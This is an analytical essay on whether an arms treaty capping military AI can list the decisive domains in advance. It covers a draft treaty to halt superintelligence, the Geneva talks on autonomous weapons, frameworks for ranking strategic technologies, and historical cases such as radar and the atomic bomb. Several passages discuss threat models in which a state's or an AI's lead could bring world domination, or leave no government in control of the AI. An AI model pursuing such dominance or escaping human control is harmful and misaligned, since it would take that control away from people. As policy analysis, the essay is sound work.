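# Whether a treaty capping military AI can list the decisive domains in advance

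## What a cap on military AI would have to name

A cap on military AI is a treaty rule that limits how capable AI systems may be in some military use, such as choosing targets or moving supplies. No treaty contains one yet. The idea responds to a gap in a proposed international agreement to stop governments and companies from building AI that outdoes people at every mental task. Such an agreement would limit how general AI systems may become, but it would mostly not restrict a system that does a single military job extremely well. Anyone who wants to close the gap has to choose which jobs to cap before knowing which will matter most.

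A narrow tool is an AI system built for one kind of task, such as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. A generality limit restricts how broad a range of tasks an AI system may perform. The chess program would satisfy any such limit, and so would a program that found hidden submarines very reliably but could do nothing else. A capability cap instead limits how well AI systems may perform in a stated military use. A domain is a field of use, such as targeting or logistics, that a treaty treats as one unit.

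### The gap in a generality limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of this kind article by article, with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces the halt.

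The drafters would have preferred to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. As a proxy, they limited the number of arithmetic operations used in training, known as FLOP, which inspectors can count. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer's government must report the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Runs below 10^22 are unrestricted. Article VIII restricts research, since better algorithms would otherwise make up for the missing computation. The drafters want this restriction to be as limited as possible, stopping work that leads to more capable general models while leaving developers free to build safe and beneficial narrow ones.

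These rules would leave a military considerable room to build a narrow tool. The draft lets anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s, a standard AI chip, outside monitored facilities; in 2025 that many cost about $500,000. Running at half its rated speed, such a cluster can perform 10^22 operations in roughly two weeks. Whether that is enough for a first-rate targeting tool depends on the task, but the same amount of computation achieves more each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. If narrow tools followed the same trend, a tool that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 in a little over four years. The research restrictions are meant to end that trend for general models but leave work on narrow ones alone.

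Larger narrow tools would meet more resistance. An American laboratory training a targeting system at 10^23 FLOP would have to open its code and data to review and wait for a Chinese inspector's signature, and few defence ministries would accept that. Under the draft, the coalition's technical body may exempt bigger runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe, unless Washington or Beijing vetoes the exemption. In If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant of the same text, exemptions instead need two thirds of a fifteen-member council. Both drafts use "safe" to mean far from superintelligence, so an exempted system could still affect the military balance. Software that steers a driverless car will, with some changes, steer a driverless supply truck. The drafters also think their definition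 of AI may be too broad and would like it to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers and image recognition, but drones also use image recognition to distinguish tanks from buses.

This is deliberate. Scher and colleagues list capabilities that undermine deterrence and reward a first strike among the dangers of AI as a tool, which they judge humanity would probably survive. They built their treaty around the one danger they think humanity would not survive. A government worried about losing a war to a rival's narrow AI tools would need more than that treaty.

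Older arms treaties show what a cap has to name. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. START, the American–Soviet treaty of 1991, allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 even listed by name the ships to be scrapped. In each case the negotiators settled on a thing, a unit and a number, and Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps because they prevent disputes over vague wording. A capability cap on AI needs all three, starting with the thing, because an inspector told to enforce a limit on "military AI" would not know whether it covered targeting software, spare-parts forecasts or payroll.

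### What states have named so far

States have singled out two military uses of AI for possible restraint: weapons that attack without a human decision, and the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a kind of list. Its prohibitions are in five protocols, and *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) explains that each protocol sets rules for one category of weapon. The protocol on blinding lasers forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. A laser designed only to dazzle for a few minutes falls outside that wording, because a closed list covers only what it names.

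The draft autonomous weapons protocol in Geneva deals with systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, and would require "context appropriate human judgment and control" over them, according to the Indian news outlet ThePrint. On its face, this wording leaves out a program that draws up a target list for an officer to approve, however good the program is and however little time the officer has. The test is whether a person takes part, which is a different kind of rule from a ceiling on capability, and the Geneva wording contains no such ceiling.

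The expert group that worked on this text adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, with twenty-five days of meetings in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the committees at the convention's November review conference, then proposed a slower timetable of fifteen days of meetings in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cited a 29 October vote in which 163 countries backed a resolution as evidence that most governments want international controls on AI weapons.

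The review conference's decision, reached early on 21 November 2026, fell short of both proposals. The conference gave its expert group a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, the legal news service Jurist reported. The group will draft provisions and recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, a choice the states postponed until the drafting ends. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and it also raised procedural objections. Supporters of a treaty replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting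 decisions in mind.

The convention works by consensus, so a single objector can stop a text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for a treaty, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one in its statement on the outcome (ICRC, 2026). The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Both can be right, because the parties have agreed that this domain deserves some sort of instrument but not that it should be binding.

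In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, whose countries are the two leading AI powers, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint statement was political, with no legal force and no means of verification. The UN General Assembly took up the wider subject of AI in nuclear command and control in a 2025 resolution. The presidents' statement covers only who makes the decision. It sets no limit on AI that tracks missile submarines or sorts early-warning data, though either could shape what a president believes in the minutes before deciding.

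The General Assembly's resolution 80/58 has the widest scope of these texts because it covers AI in the military domain as a whole. It sets no cap, and resolutions of this kind do not oblige states to act. So far, governments have asked for very little when addressing military AI broadly, and their more specific requests have each covered a single use and asked that a human be involved in it.

### The coverage argument

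The coverage problem is the difficulty of naming in advance every domain that will turn out to matter. Negotiators can get a list wrong by leaving domains out or by including too many.

Omission means leaving a domain off the list that later proves decisive. A state that keeps to the treaty cuts back in the listed domains, while its rival can pull ahead in the unlisted one without breaking a rule. The compliant state then has no violation to complain of and no right to inspect. Over-inclusion means capping a domain that proves harmless or mainly civilian. Suppose a treaty capped route-planning software because armies use it. The cap would disrupt the daily work of ports, hospitals and delivery firms, inspectors would have to spend their time checking warehouses, and the affected industries would lobby their governments to leave the treaty. The exemptions for cars and medicine in the superintelligence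 draft are there to avoid problems of this sort. Lengthening a list to guard against omission makes over-inclusion more likely, so negotiators cannot solve the problem simply by being cautious.

The case against relying on lists is an argument with four premises:

1. An enforceable cap must name the domains that it covers.
2. Negotiators cannot reliably foresee which domains will be decisive, meaning those that could give one state a lead large and lasting enough to impose its will on its rivals before they can catch up or adapt.
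3. States will not agree to name the decisive domains that they do foresee.
4. Capping some domains moves money and effort to the rest, an effect known as displacement.

Therefore the most dangerous domains stay unregulated.

A cap that reaches only the domains it names can miss a decisive one, either because nobody foresaw it or because someone foresaw it and kept it out of the negotiations. This conclusion doesn't depend on displacement, the shift of military effort into unlisted domains. Displacement adds a stronger claim, that the list makes unlisted domains more dangerous than they would have been without a treaty. A reader can accept that lists are incomplete and still reject that claim.

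Each premise is also open to doubt. A cap would not have to name domains if an open clause, a rule that covers anything with a stated purpose or effect, can be enforced. Even if negotiators cannot reliably foresee the decisive domains, foreseeing half of them would leave them much better placed than foreseeing none. The premise about what states will agree to name fits the Geneva outcome fairly well, since the states that resisted binding rules include leading developers of the weapons in question. It fits the Biden–Xi statement badly, because the two presidents named nuclear launch and few domains are more dangerous, although neither gave up any capability by naming it.

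People who draft such agreements already worry about displacement. Scher and colleagues warn that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence through other kinds of AI that the ban doesn't cover. They restrict both research and computation for a similar reason, since progress would continue through one if only the other were limited. These predictions concern people who all want more capable AI. They may apply less well to armies, which want many different things, because a general who is denied a better targeting system may have no equally good use for the money.

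The opposing view is that a list of the known dangers may be worth having even if it is incomplete. The ban on blinding lasers is not generally called a failure for leaving out other lasers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring the bomb, but, as Scher and colleagues note, it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. The treaty's gap was in membership, while a list's gap would be in subject matter, but in either case a partial restraint can still prevent some of the harm.

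A treaty can also allow its list to grow. In an emergency, the superintelligence draft lets the head of its technical body immediately change the thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. A military treaty could handle its list of domains the same way. How useful this would be depends heavily on who has to consent, since under the consensus rule in Geneva, one new entry has taken more than a decade and is still unfinished.

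A list can therefore be justified without naming every decisive domain, as long as the danger it removes from the domains it caps exceeds the danger that displaced effort adds to the others plus what civilian users lose through over-inclusion. Even a short list meets this condition if displacement is weak, but it could leave its members worse off than no list if most of the effort moves into uninspected domains that are just as dangerous.

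## What makes a military advantage decisive

Whether a list of capped domains leaves out the decisive ones depends on what "decisive" means, and people who write about military AI use the word in at least three ways.

In the battlefield sense, an advantage is decisive if it wins a battle or a campaign. Ukraine's drones come close. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson 2026), an opinion essay that relies partly on figures from Ukrainian commanders, reports that Ukraine hit 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026 alone, that drones caused 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, and that Russia could no longer advance. But the drones did not give Ukraine the means to end the war, and Russia kept fighting and firing ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities.

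In the coercive sense, an advantage is decisive if it makes a rival give way without a fight. A state that could reliably destroy an opponent's nuclear missiles before launch would rarely need to do so, because the threat would be enough. The case against listing decisive domains in advance relies on something close to this sense, but also requires the advantage to last.

The dominance sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to dominate the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines such an advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count Bostrom among the writers who argue that whoever reaches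 superintelligence first could take over the world.

Two negotiators who agreed to cap "the decisive domains" could write lists with hardly an entry in common, depending on whether they had battlefield success, coercion or dominance in mind. A battlefield list would be long, since almost anything an army does can decide a campaign, from recognising targets to repairing trucks. A coercion list could be much shorter, because it would cover only the jobs that threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, such as finding submarines, intercepting missiles and breaking into command networks. It might leave out image recognition for drones, which could be at the top of the battlefield list. A dominance list would focus less on military tasks than on AI that speeds up economic growth or research, including research on AI itself. It could be almost empty, because the draft treaty on superintelligence already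 restricts much of that research.

### Ranking domains with a formula

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a way to rank technologies. They call an asset strategic if a country needs attention from the highest levels of the state to secure its welfare against rivals, and they summarise the idea in a formula:

Strategic level of asset = importance × externality × nationalization

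Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on someone other than the firm or military service making the decision. Firms and services left to themselves therefore invest too little or run too much risk. Nationalization here means how far the externality favours one nation over its rivals, not state ownership. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization because its benefits soon spread abroad.

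Ding and Dafoe describe three logics by which externalities arise. The cumulative logic applies where early experience keeps latecomers out. It has applied to aircraft engines since 1945, because development is so expensive and the learning curve so steep that Chinese defence firms still lagged the top producers despite government support. The infrastructure logic applies where an asset improves much of an economy or a military at once, and its builders capture only part of the gain. American railroads improved much of the economy between 1850 and 1890 by letting workers move, factories grow and food reach distant markets. The dependency logic applies to supplies that an enemy can cut off and that have few substitutes. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, an ingredient of explosives, and in the First World War the British blockade kept them from Germany. All three logics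 have applied to oil and computer chips.

Because the factors multiply, a score near zero on any of them makes the product small. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so Ding and Dafoe do not count it as strategic.

Ding and Dafoe designed the framework to guide a national government's own technology policy, and its externality factor is poorly suited to drafting a treaty. The factor shows where ministers need to correct an oversight by firms or military services. They point out that even nuclear weapons can score low on externality because governments already give them their full attention, yet no arms control negotiator would drop nuclear weapons from a list for that reason. For a treaty, a high externality score is more useful as a warning that rivals may be neglecting a domain, and that a government that stopped neglecting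 it could pull ahead unexpectedly.

The following illustration uses invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Domain | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition for drones | 9 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 54 |
| Air-defence coordination | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 |
| Submarine tracking | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 | 336 |

Image recognition has the greatest military use of the three. Adding the factors would rank it just above air-defence coordination, but multiplying them gives it a score less than half as high. Its low mark for nationalization has some basis, since Ding and Dafoe expect advanced militaries to have trouble keeping a lead in image recognition for reconnaissance or predictive software for logistics, because both build directly on open civilian research. They think leads may last longer where a weapon depends on fitting AI into a more complex system.

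Small changes in circumstances can reverse the ranking. Ferguson argues that data from real combat has become a scarce military asset, and that Ukraine has the best of it while China, which has not fought a war since 1979, has little of its own. If such data gave one country's image recognition an advantage that others could not download, its nationalization score would rise from 1 to 3. That would raise the product to 162, above air-defence coordination, even though the published algorithms had not changed.

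### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for how long a lead lasts. Ding and Dafoe date their examples, such as 1914 to 1918 for nitrates, and observe that cumulative advantages generally fade as a technology matures and its designs become standard. A negotiator would need to know in advance whether an advantage will take two years to fade or thirty.

Nationalization partly reflects how fast rivals can copy a technology, but AI offers them unusual shortcuts. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that adversaries can harvest the logic of the publicly released models underneath the Pentagon's systems without breaching those systems. The technique is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Rivals could also steal a model outright. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that observers generally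 place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five means a company could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A thief would still need the skill to run and improve the stolen model. Some military knowledge is much harder to take. Ding and Dafoe cite research on stealth fighters that found the necessary know-how was spread across American organisations, so stolen blueprints and even kidnapped engineers would not deliver it.

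Rivals can also adapt without copying anything. A navy that cannot build a submarine tracker may be able to build decoys.

The formula also does not address whether an advantage survives nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI would be unlikely to free a state from the threat of losing its cities. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, without a realistic test, against forces arranged to survive it. The defender could respond in many ways, such as disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, choosing between plans by coin toss or, if missile defences became very good, smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory. Fearon concludes that a state with swarms of AI-controlled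 drones still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state that lacked them, and that the weaker state could resist coercion over its vital interests.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is less confident, mainly because nuclear forces change slowly. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI sped up science appreciably, an attacker might find new ways to defeat these systems faster than their owner could modify them. This objection is weaker against Fearon's improvised replies, which would not need a new submarine, but a government that came to rely on smuggled bombs would face a different danger instead.

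### Radar and the atomic bomb

The history of radar suggests that a technology's performance is a poor guide to the military advantage it gives. Germany's early sets were more advanced than Britain's. But as Ding and Dafoe recount, the German navy, which started work on radar in the early 1930s, shared nothing with the air force, and German leaders failed to set up a channel between the radar units, the fighter units and the command. When British bombers raided Germany two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected them, but no fighters went up to intercept them. Britain meanwhile built its less advanced sets into a working air defence system, with standard reports on the number, course and heading of enemy aircraft.

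A mid-1930s treaty capping the range or accuracy of radar sets would have bound Germany first and would not have covered the reporting procedures that made the British system work. A cap on air defence as a whole would have covered those procedures, but also every searchlight and anti-aircraft gun, and few governments would have signed it.

The atomic bomb is a better candidate for a single decisive tool, because only the United States had it from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. How decisive it was depends on whether the measure is battlefield victory, coercion or world dominance. On the battlefield, Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, though historians still dispute how much the bombs contributed. The monopoly was disappointing as a means of coercion. Without a bomb of its own, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West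 Berlin in 1948. Fear of the bomb may have been one reason Moscow did not shoot down the planes of the Western airlift that broke the blockade. The monopoly never brought the United States close to world dominance.

The United States kept its nuclear superiority after it lost its monopoly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes early American nuclear policy as an attempt to lock in the advantage by enlarging the stockpile. The gap still narrowed, and much of it had disappeared by the early 1960s, when policy shifted to mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side could win a nuclear war. The United States held a large lead in an extremely powerful weapon for well over a decade, but that lead did not let it dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

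The atomic bomb would have been easier to list in a treaty than Britain's advantage in radar. After Hiroshima, any negotiator could have named the weapon and the materials that went into it. The radar advantage was spread across an organisation, so naming any single piece of equipment would not have identified it.

### Whether one tool can be enough

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". AGI means AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre's example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in enemy networks that its first cyber strike would leave the victim unable to strike back. Mitre was discussing general AI, but such a strike is a single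 task, so a narrow tool might one day be able to carry it out.

The belief that such weapons are coming can do harm even if they never arrive. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the AI race as a mathematical game and finds that adding wonder weapons strengthens the incentive to compete and reduces stability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage. They recommend making the American AI sector more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI weapons, whoever wins the race.

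Sceptics reply that armies win through organisation and widespread adoption. Mitre's own testimony supports this view, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz for the claim that, in the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first. Adoption is slow, and Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as the case study. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sees AI already playing a growing part in intelligence analysis and decision support, but expects more difficulty with autonomous physical systems. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, suggests that the US military might have to change important parts of how it traditionally operates to exploit AI.

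Ferguson names four determinants of military power in the age of AI and drones: factories, AI capability, training data, and the political and organisational ability to use them. The last is perhaps the most important. He argues that the United States fared badly against Iran in 2026, despite having the world's most advanced AI industry, because it had no large drone force. A Pentagon plan announced three months before the war aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, roughly a twentieth of Ukraine's production. The essay is polemical and its verdict on the war is disputable, but the drone shortage is a concrete example of a country having advanced AI without the equipment to use it.

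Those who expect a lead in AI to compound think this history will be a poor guide. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a country with better AI can use it to develop still better AI and to advance in other technologies, so a small initial lead could quickly shift the balance of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid enough takeoff a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. If so, four years of monopoly would be more than enough. Rendall and colleagues see the early stages of this compounding in the crucial role that AI coding agents now play in AI engineering.

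Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI could overwhelm a country equipped with today's systems, but doubt that a leader would get so far ahead of a serious competitor. They imagine numbered levels of capability, where level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. A rival that saw itself falling far behind could steal the leader's model, sabotage the project or bomb the data centre. Very fast progress would also make it more likely that no government stayed in control of the resulting AI. They say none of these points is conclusive.

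The sceptics have the stronger argument about narrow tools. A military advantage compounds when AI improves AI, and a submarine tracker cannot design its successor. A treaty that limited generality and restricted AI research would prevent most of this compounding. A state with a superior narrow tool would still have to procure it, train people to use it and reorganise its forces, while its rivals watched and adapted. The main exceptions are narrow tools that design chips or discover better training methods. Their gains could compound without the tools being general, so they belong on a list even though neither looks like a weapon.

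### Listing a tool in its setting

Ding and Dafoe write that an asset's strategic level is "not intrinsic to the good or technology itself". It depends on how fast technology crosses borders and on what strategy a state pursues. The same goes for decisiveness, as the history of cyber weapons illustrates. Officials and theorists have long called these weapons strategic, but Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) reports that attackers have almost always used them for tactical ends. They could not predict the effects with confidence, had to work around complex secrecy rules and never had enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to change this mainly by relieving the shortage of experts. Cyber operations may therefore belong on a treaty's list now, even if a negotiator would have been right to omit them in 2015.

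Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opponent. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a program that found submarines reliably could threaten its whole deterrent. The same program would matter much less to a country that relies on mobile missile launchers on land. The two governments could disagree about whether to cap submarine tracking, and each could be right about its own situation.

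An accurate entry would therefore have to describe what a tool does, what it is connected to and whom it threatens. A domain name such as "targeting" covers much that is harmless and can still miss a dangerous combination of ordinary parts, as a cap on radar sets would have done. Ding and Dafoe found a similar fault in American lists of critical technologies from the 1980s and 1990s, which named whole industries where only a few products mattered.

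Settings change at different speeds, however, which helps the drafters of a coercion list. The Columbia-class submarines are due to serve until late in the century, so a cap on tools that threaten them could stay relevant for decades. A battlefield list would age much faster. Ukrainian drone makers now release new products within weeks, so a precise description of today's drones could be obsolete before the treaty came into force.

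## How military AI can be divided into domains

Negotiators have to agree on what counts as a domain before they can argue about which domains to cap. They could divide military AI by the weapon it goes into, the function it serves, the technical task it performs or its effect on the adversary. Whether a list of domains covers a particular piece of software can depend on which of these divisions they use.

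An army headquarters might use a scheduling tool to plan its jobs. Every evening, staff officers would enter a list of jobs and the positions of their trucks, aircraft, crews and fuel, and the tool would work out who should go where and when. Some jobs would be supply convoys and others strike missions, but scheduling either is the same mathematical problem of matching a limited number of vehicles to places and deadlines.

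### Four ways to divide the field

Most arms treaties set limits by type of weapon. A treaty on military AI could do the same by listing anti-tank missiles, drones and combat aircraft, and capping the AI on board each. The list would cover the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile, which Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Its software learned from more than 800,000 images of targets, so that in an emergency the missile can lock on to a fixed target without an operator. An inspector would know to look for that software in the missile. But the scheduling tool runs on a server, not in a weapon, so the list would miss its use for both convoys and strikes. The list would also miss Lavender, an Israeli database that reportedly scores people on how likely they are to pose a threat and flags the highest scorers for possible attack.

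Wood and colleagues sort military AI by function instead. They have four groups:

- decision support, which includes analysing intelligence and recommending targets
- autonomous engagement, from missiles that guide themselves over the last stretch to swarms of drones
- process optimisation, which covers logistics, maintenance, mid-air refuelling and wargames
- bureaucracy, such as GAMECHANGER, a tool that searches the Pentagon's own policies

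They call this taxonomy loose because many systems combine several kinds of AI and the groups overlap. The scheduling tool falls into two groups, since planning convoys is process optimisation and planning strikes is closer to decision support. If a treaty capped only decision support, the tool's owner could register it as logistics software and show inspectors a convoy plan. If the treaty also capped process optimisation, it would cover programs that predict when an engine needs a new part.

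A division by technical task would use entries such as image recognition, language processing, route planning and optimisation. The scheduling tool would then fall only under optimisation, whatever the vehicles carry. This division also makes it easier to set a numerical limit, because engineers can score a program on a fixed set of scheduling problems, whereas "decision support" has no obvious score. However, it would also cover civilian software, since airlines and parcel companies have the same scheduling problems. If the treaty exempted that software, an army could buy it. Dividing by task also splits up systems that soldiers use as one. MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir, uses image recognition to track vehicles and language processing to search text for intelligence, so it would need at least two entries.

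An entry defined by effect might read "tools that let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before launch". This comes closest to what negotiators care about. It would normally leave out the convoys, and whether it covered the strikes would depend on the targets. Software used to plan the bombing of bridges would fall outside the entry until someone used it, with no change to its code, to time two hundred strikes to reach every missile launcher within minutes. An inspector would have to read war plans to tell the difference, and no government will show them.

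Domains chosen by their effect can also include large areas of civilian activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a general AI model, gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples of fields where automated research could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. Energy and robotics are largely civilian industries.

Drafters can combine these approaches. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes two criteria for extra oversight. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises. These criteria would cover programs like Lavender, which the draft wording in Geneva appears to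 leave out. They would probably also cover the scheduling tool when it plans strikes. But engineers can also build schedulers from older mathematical methods that involve no learning, and those would not meet the first criterion even if they planned strikes.

Function is probably the most workable basis for a list. Armed forces organise their staffs and budgets by function, so each entry would have officials responsible for it. But tools that serve two functions would need a separate rule, such as applying the stricter cap.

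### Which technologies states have managed to limit

The fullest test of how a technology's character affects arms control is *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023). It examines why states have limited some military technologies and not others, when almost all of them have some civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe identified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution, and checked them against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Rockets, spacecraft, biotechnology, drones and firearms changed so much over time that each counts twice, which gives 29 episodes.

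Vaynman and Volpe rated each episode high or low on two dimensions, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They judged it by what the technology looks like, how it is made, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. They judged it by the range of uses and the cost of each extra unit.

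The two dimensions create different problems for a treaty. Inspectors need to see more to catch cheating when military and civilian uses look alike. If a technology is used everywhere, inspectors who see more will also learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Combining the two dimensions gives four predictions.

| Military and civilian uses | Range of use | Prediction | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
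| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreement possible with restricted inspections or none | 16 | Warships, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | A "dead zone" with no workable agreement | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones |

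The record fits these predictions fairly well. Nuclear plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so checking them requires people on site. States accepted these inspections partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, since intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction by its guns and armour.

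The five cases in the dead zone are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached an agreement in only one of these cases, biotechnology, where they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count that treaty as support for their theory because it has serious verification problems. Their reading is reasonable if an agreement has to be verifiable to succeed, but someone who thinks an unverified ban is still worth having would count the treaty as an exception.

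A technology can also move from one group to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American analysts could tell them apart, and the two governments later limited missiles without inspections.

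In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to discuss a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but they could not agree on where that domain ended. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans considered the Shuttle civilian and refused, but they struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify this. Two more rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed.

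Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because any signs of its purpose lie deep in the code and it is likely to support so many other systems that no state would let a rival examine it. The prediction is plausible for AI as a whole, but it depends on how negotiators define the technology. In their coding manual, Vaynman and Volpe tell researchers to check whether a different definition of a technology would change its scores. "AI" scores badly on both dimensions, but "AI that guides anti-ship missiles" might do better because it has few civilian uses.

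The evidence is also limited, since only seven of the 29 episodes fall in the best and worst groups. Researchers following the manual also note whether officials at the time worried about telling military and civilian uses apart. The ratings therefore draw partly on the same kinds of records used to explain why talks failed, which may overstate how well the theory fits.

### The technologies the study left out

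The study covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe excluded four kinds of technology:

- components, such as semiconductors
- technologies that enable or enhance weapons, such as electricity and stealth
- support and logistics, including railways, communication and cryptologic technology
- the means of production

A railway carriage enters the data only if it carries a gun.

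To show what difference this made, they scored twelve of the excluded technologies. They rated ten, including railways, satellite navigation and high-performance computers, as both hard to distinguish and widely integrated. They rated the other two, stealth and communication, as easy to distinguish. But they rated the telegraph, which is a means of communication, as hard to distinguish, so scores in this part of the field seem to depend heavily on how broad a category is.

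Vaynman and Volpe write that no international agreement has limited these technologies and that states have not seriously considered one. Including the technologies would have made agreements look even rarer in the dead zone. They judged that this would exaggerate the effect of technology, because states had little to gain from mutual restraint in these fields, where competition can leave both sides better off.

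Most military AI resembles the excluded technologies more than the included ones. Under the study's rules, the scheduling tool and AI that breaks codes would both count as support. The forecast for AI therefore applies a theory tested on weapons to a field that is mostly not weapons. Nobody tried to negotiate a railway treaty, so the lack of one is weak evidence that a cap on logistics software would fail. It also doesn't show that such software is harmless. States had little to gain from limiting railways together, but if a logistics tool ever gave one side a decisive advantage, its rival would have a great deal to gain from a cap, though the tool would be no easier to inspect.

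The exclusion matters to someone drafting a list mainly because the drafter could omit support technologies without ever judging them unimportant. Past treaties are the natural place to look for entries, but they are about weapons, so a list modelled on them would leave support technologies out.

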